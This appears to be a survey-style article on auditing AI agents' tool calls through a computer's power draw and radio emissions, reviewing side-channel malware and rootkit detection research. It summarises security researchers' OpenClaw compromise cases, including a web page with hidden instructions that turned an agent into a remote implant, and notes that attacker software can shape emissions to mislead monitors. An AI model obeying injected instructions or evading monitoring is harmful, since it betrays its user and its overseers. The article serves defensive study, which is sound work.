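# Power and electromagnetic emissions as an audit trail for AI agents' tool calls on a compromised computer

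## Why a computer's emissions could serve as a record of what an agent did

Side-channel auditing of AI agents is a proposed way to check an agent's actions by measuring the computer it runs on from outside. A side channel is a physical by-product of computing, such as power draw or radio emission, that carries information about what the computer is doing. An auditor can store the measurements on separate equipment, where the computer's own software cannot rewrite them, an arrangement engineers call out-of-band. Researchers have used this method to look for malware since at least 2013. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the only published system that applies it to AI agents, using a pair of radio receivers.

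### The agent, the host and the log

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by acting on other software. A tool call is one of these actions, such as reading a file, querying a database or running a command. The host is the computer that runs the agent's software and local tools. The language model often runs elsewhere, in a data centre.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a contract and email the summary to a colleague. The agent reads the file, summarises it and sends the email, and after each step its software adds a line to a log with the tool's name, the time and the inputs. Between the summary and the email, an attacker who controls the computer's operating system makes the agent read a file of passwords and send it to an outside server, then deletes the two log lines that recorded this. Anyone who reads the log later sees only the three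 steps of the user's task.

The agent's log can't be trusted on a compromised host, meaning a computer whose operating system an attacker fully controls. Everything the agent writes passes through the operating system, so the attacker can edit any file and interfere with the programs that report events. Copying each line to another machine as soon as it appears protects old entries from later editing, but does nothing about an entry that was false when the host sent it. Gan and colleagues argue that more elaborate software monitors, including those that run inside the core of the operating system, have the same weakness because they share a trust boundary with the attacker, who can forge their records or stop them from detecting events.

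Attackers can take over the computer an agent runs on. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four cases involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts on its user's own machine. In the most serious, a researcher found that a single click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off confirmation requests and run commands directly on the host. MITRE describes the result as a full host compromise. In another, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and obtained the highest level of privilege through them, though only inside a container, an isolated part of the machine. The other two cases involved a poisoned add-on package, which was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, and a web page whose hidden instructions turned the agent into a remotely controlled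 implant.

All four were findings or demonstrations by security researchers, so they show that attackers could take over such hosts but not how often criminals had done it. Later reports come closer to showing criminal use. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) described add-on packages already in circulation. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) described fake tool servers (programs that offer an agent extra tools) that start password-stealing software on Windows before the agent makes its first tool call. Running malware on a host still falls short of controlling its operating system, and thieves can steal passwords without touching a log. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker does control the operating system. That is reasonable for a defence meant to survive the worst case, but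 the OpenClaw cases include no example of an attacker forging an agent's log.

### What an audit trail should establish

An audit trail that could replace the log in the example would have to establish five things about each tool call: which tool ran, when it ran, where it came in the order of calls, what arguments it received and what result it returned. (An argument is an input to a tool, such as a file's name or an email's recipient.)

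Each item helps reveal a kind of tampering. Gan and colleagues use the term workflow hijacking for unauthorised changes to an agent's sequence of tool calls. An attacker may insert, omit or substitute a call, and a record of which tools ran would expose all three. The record must preserve order to expose reordering, such as when an agent makes a payment before the check that should have come first. Gan and colleagues also list two attacks that leave the sequence unchanged. In one, the right tool runs with altered arguments, so that the summary goes to a stranger. In the other, a legitimate tool returns a corrupted result and the agent acts on it. The record needs times to let investigators match outside measurements to particular steps.

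Power and radio measurements will probably meet some of these five needs better than others. They should show clearly when calls happened, since a burst of activity has a definite start and end. They can identify a tool if its work leaves a distinctive pattern, called a signature, and combining the tools' identities with the times gives the order of calls. Arguments and results are likely to be harder to recover. Reading a file of several gigabytes takes visibly more work than reading a short note, but sending an email to one address takes almost the same work as sending it to another.

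Calls to remote services are also difficult to identify, because the work happens on another computer. When an agent asks an online bank to look up an account, the bank's computers do the search. The host sends a short request, waits and receives a reply, so its side channel shows little more than network activity and idle time. An instruction to close the account might look much the same. If the language model runs in a data centre, the second step of the example, the summary, also consists of sending text and waiting.

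An auditor also needs the agent's plan, stored where the compromised host cannot alter it. Five measured bursts of activity, for example, are suspicious only when compared with a plan that had three steps.

### Why computing produces signals

Modern processors are built from transistors that act as switches, in a circuit design called CMOS. A gate, the smallest logical unit, holds its output at a low voltage for 0 or a high voltage for 1. Ideally, current flows only when an output changes. The output wire and the gates it feeds behave like a small capacitor, which stores electric charge, and changing the output from 0 to 1 charges it from the power supply.

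The energy this takes leads to the standard formula for dynamic power, the power a chip spends on switching. WPI's *Power Analysis and Optimization*, a university lecture on chip design, derives it from a single gate. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V stores ½CV² of energy and turns another ½CV² into heat on the way. When the output falls back to 0, the stored half becomes heat as well. One rise and fall therefore costs CV². Multiplying by the number of such events per second gives

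P = αCV²f

where P is dynamic power in watts, C is the total capacitance that the circuit can switch, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of steps the circuit takes each second. The remaining symbol, α, is the activity factor: the probability that a given output rises from 0 to 1 during one step. For a gate that computes "A and B" from random inputs, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so the chance of a 0 followed by a 1 is ¾ × ¼, or 3/16. UT Austin's *VLSI-1 Class Notes* (2018) give 0.1 to 0.2 as typical for ordinary gates.

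Software affects dynamic power mainly through α. The capacitance is fixed when the chip is made, but a program that compresses data uses different circuits, and more of them, than a program waiting for the network. Doubling α doubles dynamic power if nothing else changes. Most current machines also raise and lower V and f to suit the load, so a change in power can reflect the machine's energy-saving policy as well as the work itself. Chips also draw some static power, from current that leaks even when nothing switches and increases as the chip warms.

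A current probe measures the sum of all this. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) describes the simplest version, in which an engineer places a small resistor in the supply line, measures the voltage across it and divides by the resistance to get the current. The method is cheap, but it gives only one number at a time for everything downstream of the resistor, and where the measurement is taken matters a good deal. In *Exploring Power Side-Channel Challenges in Embedded Systems Security* (2024), Narimani, Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify power recordings from one device running the same firmware. It was right 91% of the time when they measured at the processor's own pins and 53% when they measured at the circuit board's supply, where the other components added noise.

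A changing electric current gives off electromagnetic waves, and a computer's circuit-board tracks and cables act as accidental antennas for them. The resulting unintended signal is called an emanation. Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, in *The EM Side–Channel(s)* (2002), distinguish direct emanations, which come straight from the switching currents, from fainter ones that are carried by a stronger signal already present in the machine. The carrier is usually the processor's clock, which produces a steady signal at its own frequency and at multiples of it. Nearby circuits make that signal slightly stronger and weaker as they work, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave to transmit speech.

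Agrawal and colleagues showed the difference with a smart card running at 3.68 MHz. They programmed it to repeat a loop of 13 clock cycles about 283,000 times per second. In a direct recording from a probe beside the chip, the loop was visible on a plot of signal strength against frequency only when the scale was logarithmic. They then tuned a receiver to 150.88 MHz, the 41st multiple of the clock, and extracted the changes in signal strength. With the same probe and about the same number of repetitions, a peak at 283 kHz now stood out. They could see that a loop was running and how long each pass took without decoding any instructions.

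A software-defined radio does this kind of tuning in software. It turns a slice of the radio spectrum into a stream of numbers that record the strength and phase of the incoming wave, and a program does the rest. Gan and colleagues model what such a receiver obtains as

X = H × (E₁ + E₂ + …) + N

Here each E is the emission of one component, such as the processor, the memory or a voltage regulator. H is the effect of the path from the machine to the antenna, and N is noise from the receiver and the surroundings. Radio is appealing because different components may dominate at different frequencies, so a receiver can separate activity that a current probe combines. Its main weakness is that H changes if somebody moves the antenna or the furniture, which changes the recorded pattern even though the computer is doing the same work.

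### From eavesdropping to monitoring

For most of their history, side channels were used to steal secrets. The National Security Agency's *TEMPEST* (1972), a declassified internal history named after the cover name for the problem, traces the American discovery to Bell Telephone's laboratory in 1943. A researcher was testing a machine that enciphered teletype messages and noticed that an oscilloscope across the room showed a spike each time the machine advanced. The spikes revealed the unenciphered text. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from the Corps's cipher centre in New York, recorded for an hour, and within three or four hours produced about 75% of the text. In later tests the agency found that every cipher machine radiated, and that the voltage on some machines' power lines fluctuated with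 the number of rotors in motion.

The subject stayed largely secret for decades, although people who worked with computers knew about the emissions. Anderson's *Side Channels* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes how a radio tuned to the clock of an IBM 1401 in Glasgow in 1972 gave a loud whistle that varied with the data. Some programmers used the sound to find faults in their code. Public research accelerated after 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed how to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from a distance with a modified television set.

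Power analysis followed in the 1990s, when Kocher, Jaffe and Jun found that they could see the 16 rounds of a common encryption method by eye in a recording of a smart card's power use. To recover secrets that were not visible this way, they recorded many encryptions, guessed a small part of the key, and used the guess to predict one bit inside each encryption. They sorted the recordings into two piles by that bit and subtracted one pile's average from the other's. A right guess leaves spikes in the difference, while a wrong guess sorts the recordings more or less at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as recordings accumulate. One spike was about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point. Kocher and colleagues extracted keys from almost 50 products by power analysis, and according to Anderson the discovery delayed the spread of smart cards by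 two to three years. Using radio emissions instead, Agrawal and colleagues picked up informative signals from a server's encryption accelerator up to forty feet away.

These successes do not carry over directly to auditing, because an auditor gets only one chance to measure each tool call, while an eavesdropper can average out the noise over thousands of measurements of the same circuit processing the same secret key. But an auditor needs less detail, and can recognise that a machine spent four seconds compressing a file without recovering any individual bit.

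In 2015 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a $36 million programme on the defensive use of emissions, called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security (LADS). According to DARPA's *LADS* page, the aim was a separate device that would use a machine's involuntary emissions to confirm which software it was running and what state it was in, down to the function or even the instruction. The main targets were small embedded computers. Defense One's *Pentagon takes an analog approach to securing the Internet of Things* (2015) gives the example of a controller that opens and closes a door in a secure building, for which conventional security software might cost too much. The programme's manager, Angelos Keromytis, said that "there's no way for the malware to directly reach through air" to the monitor, in remarks that OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016) reproduced from Bloomberg.

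LADS has since ended. One of its projects, which ran from 2016 to 2020, produced a radio monitor called CAMELIA. Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues tested it at distances from 1 to 600 feet and concluded that it met or exceeded all of DARPA's targets (*Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)*, 2021). CAMELIA uses a model of the monitored program, built in advance from recordings of valid runs, to predict which stretch of code may come next, then checks whether the incoming signal fits. That suits a door controller, which runs the same program for years. An agent's host is a general-purpose computer whose work changes with every request, so its range of valid behaviour is much larger and harder to record.

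### Measures of detection

A monitor compares new measurements with reference recordings of permitted work, which its builders collected beforehand. It can use these recordings in two main ways. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of each kind of work, such as file reads, database queries and known attacks. It can identify the kinds of work it was trained on, but it has to assign every measurement to one of its labels, so it may give a harmless label to an attack unlike any in its training. A one-class detector is trained only on permitted work and flags whatever looks different. It can catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless changes, whether from a software update or from drift, a change in the signal over time while the work stays the same.

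Researchers report the success of both with a few statistics. For example, a set of 1,000 recordings might include 100 that contain a hijack and 900 that contain only permitted work. A detector might correctly flag 90 of the hijacks and wrongly flag 18 of the permitted recordings.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | Share of hijacks that the detector flags | 90/100 = 90% |
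| False positive rate | Share of permitted recordings that it flags | 18/900 = 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged recordings that are hijacks | 90/108 = 83% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.87 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | F1 for each class separately, then the plain average | (0.87 + 0.98)/2 = 0.92 |

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-averaging gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. This matters because plain accuracy can be high even for a useless detector. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 900 of these 1,000 recordings correctly, for an accuracy of 90%, but its macro-averaged F1 would be 0.47. Guessing scores far lower when there are many classes, about 0.06 for sixteen equally common kinds of work.

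Most detectors give each recording a score and raise an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hijacks but also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises that trade-off across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hijack scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted recording. If two hijacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two permitted recordings score 0.5 and 0.2, the hijack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

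The share of alarms that are real in use depends on how common hijacks are, so the rates in the table can't determine it on their own. Suppose the same detector is run on 10,000 recordings and only 10 contain a hijack. It still catches 9 of them, but a 2% false positive rate now produces about 200 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 23 is real.

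## Detecting malware from power draw and radio emissions

Much of the early defensive research on side channels aimed to detect malware, which is simpler than auditing an agent's tool calls. A malware monitor only has to decide whether a machine is doing something besides its usual work, and its accuracy depends heavily on how varied that work is.

### A power monitor for hospital equipment

Many medical devices are ordinary Windows computers attached to specialised machinery, so ordinary malware can infect them. As Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) explained in *WattsUpDoc*, hospitals often couldn't protect these devices with antivirus software. Some ran custom software for which no antivirus program existed. Others ran Windows, but their manufacturers refused to support any software they had not installed themselves. Some manufacturers even forbade security updates because they believed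 they could not certify a device's safety if its software changed, although the US Food and Drug Administration advised otherwise. The US Department of Veterans Affairs recorded 207 confirmed malware infections in 35 months, even though its administrators kept the devices on separate parts of the network, as the manufacturers advised.

Clark and colleagues measured power at the wall socket instead. They put a 0.1-ohm resistor in the neutral line of a standard outlet, plugged the device in, and recorded the voltage across the resistor 250,000 times per second with a separate instrument. The device needed no new software, hardware changes or network connection.

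A program cut each recording into five-second windows and reduced each window to 18 numbers. Eight described the distribution of the readings, such as their mean, variance, minimum and maximum. The other ten gave the energy in successive 250 Hz-wide frequency bands, which captured rapid and repeated changes. Three standard classifiers then each labelled the window normal or abnormal. The simplest took the majority label of the three most similar windows in the training data. The others were a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a small neural network.

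The researchers tested a compounder, which mixes liquid nutrients for intravenous feeding, and an industrial computer of the kind that controls equipment in electrical substations. Both ran an embedded version of Windows XP that lacked components antivirus programs needed. The researchers installed up to twelve of the most widespread malware programs of 2011 and 2012 on each machine. They also wrote three imitations of malware, which recorded keystrokes, opened pop-up windows or took screenshots.

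Some infections were visible by eye. The substation computer drew nearly constant power when idle, but after infection with Ramnit, a common virus, its power draw periodically rose above the normal range. The program that took a screenshot every five seconds produced an even clearer regular pattern.

| Test | Compounder | Substation computer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known malware | about 94% | 99.5% |
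| Accuracy on unknown malware | 88.5% | 84.9% |
| Share of unknown-malware windows flagged | 92.1% | 80.8% |

In the test on known malware, the classifiers had trained on other windows from the same malware programs, possibly from the same recordings, which tends to raise scores. For the test on unknown malware, Clark and colleagues left a random half of the real malware programs out of the training data, tested on those programs, and repeated this ten times. They considered the results comparable to the 86% detection rate of a software-based behaviour monitor of the time.

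The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the windows came from infected machines. On the compounder, 1,845 of 2,343 did, so a detector that labeled every window infected would have been 79% accurate. Clark and colleagues did not report a false positive rate, but the compounder's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if the classifiers flagged about a quarter of the normal windows. At one window every five seconds, that would be about 180 false alarms in an hour of similar work.

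More training data might have lowered that rate. The researchers had few normal recordings because someone had to operate the compounder by hand and keep refilling its solutions. A hospital would produce such recordings every day. They also intended the system mainly to gather evidence of suspicious activity for later investigation, which makes false alarms less disruptive.

The most useful measurements also differed between the two machines. On the compounder, they were the mean and other statistics that reflect slow changes in power, probably because its pump raised the total by more than 30% whenever it switched on. On the substation computer, which had no pump, the energy between 500 and 1,000 Hz was among the best indicators. A socket measurement includes everything the machine does, so a signature reflects the whole device as well as its software.

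Clark and colleagues limited their claims to common malware not designed to avoid power analysis. They knew of no targeted attacks on medical devices outside the laboratory, so this limit was sensible for a hospital, but an audit trail for agents needs to withstand a more capable attacker.

### Why phones were harder

*Detecting Energy-Greedy Anomalies and Mobile Malware Variants* (Kim, Smith and Shin, 2008) had already proposed power monitoring for phones. It targeted malware that drains the battery and built a power signature for each malware program. But as Clark and colleagues pointed out, the system took its power readings from the phone it was meant to protect. Like an agent's log, the readings were therefore only as trustworthy as the device that recorded them.

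Tests on common Android phones in 2013 found that normal energy use varied widely from one activity to another. Malware, both real and written for the tests, added too little to detect, given the average error of the best measurement tools. This contradicted the earlier, more optimistic results, at least for modern smartphones. A monitor therefore can't rely on malware noticeably increasing a device's power use. The finding concerned how much energy malware uses, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the detailed shape of a power or radio signal.

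Malware is harder to detect from power draw when a machine's permitted work is more varied. If an idle machine draws 20 watts, give or take 0.1 watts, malware that adds half a watt is easy to see because the increase is five times the normal variation. If permitted work moves the machine's draw between 20 and 40 watts, the same increase is small compared with the normal variation, and noticing it would require knowing exactly what the machine was doing.

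Reference recordings are also harder to collect on a busy device, because it does several things at once and a power measurement shows only their combined draw. Ten activities that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, before counting differences in timing or job size. The compounder could idle, start up, shut down, flush its tubes or mix a recipe, usually one at a time. Clark and colleagues expected their method to raise false alarms on ordinary PCs, which have no consistent set of normal behaviours to learn, and an agent's host is more like a PC than a compounder.

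### Recognising disguised malware on a Raspberry Pi

Duy-Phuc Pham and three colleagues at IRISA, a computer science laboratory in Rennes, later tested a device with more varied activity. In *Obfuscation Revealed* (2021), they recorded radio emissions from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, as it ran malware. The Pi had a four-core processor and a full version of Linux, with more than 100 background processes and services left running.

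The group wanted to help malware analysts identify suspicious programs. Malware authors make this difficult through obfuscation, which is rewriting a program to look different but do the same thing. They may also write malware that stops its malicious activity when it detects monitoring software. A probe outside the computer partly avoids both problems, because it measures what the program does when it runs and leaves nothing on the machine for the malware to detect.

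Pham (2022) gives the details in a doctoral thesis, *Leveraging side-channel signals for IoT malware classification and rootkit detection*. The group used five malware families. Mirai and Bashlite take over devices and use them to flood websites with traffic, and GonnaCry encrypts files for ransom. The other two were rootkits, which hide inside the operating system, and both recorded keystrokes. The group obfuscated the first three families in several ways, which gave 30 malware programs in all. To make the malware behave normally, they supplied fake control servers, random files to encrypt and simulated typing. They also recorded harmless activities such as playing music, encoding video and taking photographs.

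For each recording, a magnetic probe above the processor fed an amplifier and an oscilloscope for 2.5 seconds. The group collected 100,000 recordings and converted each one into a spectrogram, which shows how the strength at each frequency changes over time. A full spectrogram contained too much data to process easily, so they ranked the frequency bands by a measure called normalised inter-class variance:

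NICV = Var(E[X | Y]) / Var(X)

Here X is the signal's strength in a band at a given moment and Y is the label, such as "ransomware". The numerator is the variance of the per-label averages, and the denominator is the total variance. The score ranges from 0, when a band's average strength is the same for every label, to 1, when its strength depends only on the label. The group kept at most 28 of the highest-scoring bands and used them to train several classifiers. The most accurate was usually a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition.

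| Question | Possible answers | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which type of malware, if any? | 4 | 99.8% | 25% |
| Which family, if any? | 6 | 99.6% | 17% |
| Is the program compressed to hide its code? | 2 | 95.0% | 50% |
| Which kind of obfuscation? | 7 | 82.7% | 14% |
| Which exact program? | 35 | 82.3% | 3% |

The classifier was most accurate at identifying broad categories and less accurate at identifying the exact program, mostly because it confused variants of the same family. An auditor of tool calls could similarly confuse two tools that do nearly the same work.

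The classifier also identified the malware's family about 99% of the time when the samples used forms of obfuscation missing from its training data. This suggests that it had learned something about the malware's activity, which obfuscation leaves largely unchanged. But the test was easier than identifying entirely new malware, because the classifier had already trained on other versions of Mirai, Bashlite and GonnaCry. For rootkits, it trained on one keystroke recorder and was tested on the other.

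The set-up also relied on the monitored computer to time each recording. A small program on the Pi sent the oscilloscope an electrical signal to start recording, then immediately launched the malware, so every recording began at a known point in the malware's activity. On a compromised host, the auditor would not know when an attack would begin and could not trust the host to signal it.

The experiments took place under controlled conditions on one model of computer, and Pham does not claim that the method could detect an infection on a device in use. Pham writes that analysts would need recordings from many more kinds of device to judge whether the method had any practical value outside the laboratory.

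### Drawing out hidden rootkits

Rootkits are harder to detect because they may do almost nothing until someone uses them, so most of the time there is little extra activity to measure. They typically intercept programs' requests to the operating system and change the answers, for example by leaving the attacker's files out of a directory listing.

The group's second system, ULTRA (2022), deals with this by having the computer perform what Pham calls baits, which are ordinary actions, such as listing a directory, that a rootkit is likely to intercept. Interception slightly changes which instructions the processor runs, even when the rootkit leaves the result unchanged. In one case it added only 15 instructions. ULTRA repeats the action many times, records the emissions and compares them with recordings from clean and infected devices. To bait keystroke recorders, a small circuit board plugged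 into the computer's USB port can act as a keyboard and type.

The researchers used a HackRF software-defined radio, which was cheaper than the oscilloscope in the earlier work, to record a 2 MHz slice of the spectrum through a probe about a millimetre from the processor. To choose the slice, they trained a neural network on each one from 200 MHz to 3 GHz and picked the slice whose network best separated clean recordings from infected ones. They did this for a Raspberry Pi and a Creator CI20, a small computer with a different type of processor, and collected more than 800,000 recordings. Their nine rootkits came from seven open-source families, and two were obfuscated versions of others.

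Pham reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of infected recordings flagged and the share of clean recordings passed. A detector that always gives the same answer scores 50%. With known rootkits and the directory-listing bait, the best classifier scored 100% on the CI20 and 98% on the Pi, where it flagged every infected recording and 4% of the clean ones. These figures are favourable because Pham tried averaging between one and ten recordings before each decision and reported the best result.

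The results were much less consistent when conditions changed between training and testing:

- **New rootkits.** When a classifier trained on one rootkit and had to detect a different one on the Pi, its balanced accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the pair.
- **A busier computer.** Classifiers that trained on an otherwise idle device and then monitored a busy one wrongly flagged between 84% and 100% of clean recordings. When the training data included busy periods, at least one classifier on each device made no errors.
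- **Harmless drivers.** When the researchers loaded legitimate drivers and firewall components that were missing from the training data, two of the three classifiers flagged about 88% of clean recordings. The third made no errors.
- **A different probe.** Moving the probe to another position made no difference, but replacing it with a home-made one reduced the best score to about 61%.

The second and third results matter most for a general-purpose computer, where background work and installed software change all the time. The classifiers failed by raising false alarms, treating unfamiliar but harmless activity as an infection. Training on more varied activity solved the problem in these tests, but only for activities the researchers had thought to include.

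Pham also compared ULTRA with three software tools running on the Pi. ULTRA detected all nine rootkits. The best software tool, which watches for changes to the core of the operating system, detected five, though the computer crashed during one detection. Of the other two tools, one detected two rootkits and the other detected none. ULTRA had the advantage of being trained on recordings from the same device, while the software tools were general-purpose. The comparison still supports the argument for measuring from outside the computer, because rootkits can hide from software running on it, as several did here.

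### From the laboratory to everyday monitoring

An audit of tool calls requires different kinds of work to leave signatures distinct enough for a classifier to recognise. These experiments show that this is possible, even with many background processes running. They provide less evidence of how a monitor would perform over weeks of ordinary use, when almost every recording is harmless and some of the harmless activity is new.

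In *Obfuscation Revealed*, the best classifier did not mistake any of the roughly 2,000 harmless test recordings for malware. By a standard statistical rule, zero errors in 2,000 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%. A monitor that made a decision every 2.5 seconds would make 34,560 decisions a day, and at a 0.15% error rate it would raise around 50 false alarms daily. The true rate might be far lower, but the experiment was too small to show it. The calculation also assumes that everyday activity resembles the activity in the test.

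Most other experiments in the field used fewer malware samples. *When Side-channel Meets Malware* (Pham, Marion and Heuser, 2023) compares eight systems that look for malware or abnormal behaviour through power or radio emissions. Six of them used 15 malware samples or fewer, and one of those used a single sample. It lists only two as including a proper set of harmless programs. A system that has only had to tell malware from an idle computer may have learned to detect any activity, including that of harmless programs.

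Collecting more malware would help, but it is a continuing expense. *AdvScan* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against machine-learning models through power use, notes that representative malware data is difficult to obtain and maintain. A one-class detector avoids this problem because it needs only recordings of permitted work. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes using one to screen electronic components for hidden tampering, rather than to monitor them during use. During screening, an inspector can choose what a device runs, which keeps the range of normal behaviour small.

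A one-class detector on an agent's host would run without such control over the workload. Pham warns that such detectors tend to raise many false alarms. Monitors that follow a program's flow from one loop to the next also need no malware samples, but they require a model of the permitted program.

*What's Your NIC Whispering?* (2026) uses emissions from a computer's network card to recognise threats. The network card is especially relevant to agents' calls to remote services.

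All of these systems assume that a machine's emissions reflect its work, but software can also influence those emissions. Research has shown that malware can send signals through them, and Pham cites work in which a program without special privileges shaped a computer's electromagnetic noise. An attacker can't edit what an out-of-band recorder has stored, but the attacker's software can still affect what the recorder picks up. A match with the signature of permitted work is therefore good evidence of what the computer emitted, but weaker evidence of which program was running.

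## Following a program's loops by radio: EDDIE and REMOTE

The Georgia Institute of Technology team behind CAMELIA developed several radio monitors that check whether the parts of a known program run in a permitted order. *EDDIE* (Nazari, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) detects code injected into a running program. Its successor, *REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2020), is meant to keep working when the hardware, the surroundings or the operating system's activity varies.

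### From a loop's duration to a radio frequency

Programs on small devices spend much of their time in loops, which are stretches of code that repeat. If each pass through a loop takes a time T, the processor's activity repeats 1/T times per second. This repetition slightly varies the strength of the radio signal from the processor's clock, as it did in Agrawal and colleagues' smart-card experiment. The radio spectrum then has a strong peak at the clock's frequency and smaller peaks on either side:

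f = f_clk ± 1/T, f_clk ± 2/T, …

Here f_clk is the clock frequency. The peaks at 2/T and beyond appear because the activity in a loop doesn't rise and fall as a smooth wave.

In *Spectral Profiling* (2016), Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues had already used these peaks to work out which parts of a program ran when, and how long each pass through a loop took, without changing the program. Alenka Zajic, a member of the team, said in Route Fifty's *Turning the IoT side channel from liability to asset* (2016) that the changing field provides "a pattern for what each part of the program looks like".

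One of the programs in the REMOTE tests, a temperature controller for a soldering iron, illustrates the calculation. It ran on a processor with a 1.008 GHz clock, and its main loop produced a peak 2.41 MHz away from the clock's frequency. If this is the loop's main peak, each pass took 1/2,410,000 of a second, or 415 nanoseconds, which is about 418 clock cycles. The researchers then added a few lines to the loop that could overwrite the controller's record of past temperatures. The peak moved 94 kHz closer to the clock's frequency, leaving it 2.316 MHz away. By the same calculation, each pass now took 432 nanoseconds, or about 435 cycles, so the new code added roughly 17 cycles per pass.

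Such a small delay is measurable because it recurs on every pass, which amplifies its effect in a way that doesn't happen with code that runs only once. One millisecond of signal contains about 2,400 passes through this loop and is long enough to distinguish frequencies about 1 kHz apart. One extra clock cycle per pass would move the peak by nearly 6 kHz, although real peaks are often blurred because some passes take longer than others.

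### How EDDIE checks a program

EDDIE must first be trained on the permitted program. It cuts the radio signal into short, overlapping windows and calculates the spectrum of each one. During training, the researchers add small markers to the program that record when it enters and leaves each loop, which lets them match every spectrum to a part of the code. They also analyse the source code to find which loops can follow which. This produces a map of permitted moves between parts of the program, with a set of reference spectra for each part.

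During monitoring, the program runs without markers and EDDIE compares recent spectra with the reference spectra. An exact match is unlikely, because the same loop produces slightly different spectra each time. EDDIE therefore compares how a peak's frequency is distributed in the two sets, using a standard method called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Janarthanan and Vivek's class presentation on *EDDIE* gives the calculation:

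D = max |R(x) − M(x)|

R(x) is the share of reference spectra whose peak is at or below frequency x, and M(x) is the same share for the recent spectra. The test finds a mismatch if D exceeds c√((m + n)/(mn)), where m and n are the numbers of reference and recent spectra, and c depends on how many false mismatches the operator will accept.

For example, c is about 1.36 if the operator accepts a false mismatch in 5% of tests. With 1,000 reference spectra and 20 recent ones, D must exceed 0.31 to count as a mismatch. With 100 recent spectra the threshold falls to 0.14, so the test can detect a smaller difference, but collecting the spectra takes longer. EDDIE chooses n separately for each part of the program during training. It applies the test to the strongest peak, then to the next strongest, and so on. If the signal fits none of the parts that could be running at that point, EDDIE counts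 an anomaly, and it raises an alarm after enough anomalies.

Nazari and colleagues tested EDDIE on a small Linux computer with an ARM Cortex-A8 processor and on simulated processors. Jin and Yang's class presentation on *EDDIE* describes the test on the real computer. An antenna directly above the processor fed an oscilloscope while the computer ran ten programs from MiBench, a standard collection for embedded devices. The researchers used 25 training runs for each program, then injected code in two ways. Outside the loops, they made the program open a command shell and return, which took about 476,000 instructions and 3 milliseconds. Inside a loop, they added eight instructions.

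Janarthanan and Vivek report that EDDIE's accuracy averaged 95%, with false positives below 1%. A later paper from EDDIE's team gives 92% accuracy with no false positives, perhaps because it used a stricter threshold. The delay before an alarm varied with n. *Quantitative Analysis and Reporting of Electromagnetic Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities*, Zajic and Prvulovic's summary of their grant-funded work, gives the team's detection time as under 40 milliseconds, with accuracy above 90%.

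The simulations covered 51 processor designs and used simulated power draw in place of radio. EDDIE could detect as few as two instructions added to a loop, and instructions that used memory outside the chip were easier to detect than simple arithmetic. EDDIE was about as accurate on out-of-order processors, which rearrange instructions to avoid waiting, as on in-order ones, but it took considerably longer to raise an alarm. Most laptops and servers use out-of-order processors, so this suggests that alarms would take longer on an agent's host than on a simple controller.

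### Matching the waveform instead

Outside loops, EDDIE could detect only additions of more than 500,000 instructions, according to *IDEA*, a paper by Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues from the same team. Their IDEA system compares the shape of the signal directly. They record trusted runs on a reference device known to be clean, cut the signal into overlapping snippets a few microseconds long, and store these as a dictionary. To monitor another device, IDEA rebuilds the incoming signal from the closest dictionary entries. It raises an alarm if the squared difference between the incoming and rebuilt signals, averaged over a short period, is too high.

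IDEA reliably detected as few as about 200 added instructions on a simple board with no operating system and about 800 on a Linux board. Khan and colleagues measured these limits by splicing recordings of one program into recordings of another, because real malware that runs so briefly is hard to write. They also ran imitation malware on the simple board, where the AUC was above 0.995 for ransomware and for attacks that flood a target with traffic. Small changes to a program's own code were harder to detect. For one of the three programs, catching all nine modified runs meant accepting a false positive rate of up to 12%.

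IDEA's accuracy fell quickly once the noise passed a certain level. When Khan and colleagues added artificial noise, the AUC was 0.95 with a signal ten times as strong as the noise, but 0.67 with a signal about three times as strong. Miller, Makrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Code Injections in Noisy Environments Through EM Signal Analysis*, used a different system and reported an AUC above 0.93 under much heavier noise after cleaning up the signal.

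The dictionary also has to cover the program's normal behaviour. A program with twenty nested yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ possible paths, more than a million. Khan and colleagues therefore aimed to record most paths, leaving out only rare or brief ones. They acknowledged that this becomes difficult for larger programs.

### Why EDDIE lost accuracy and what REMOTE changed

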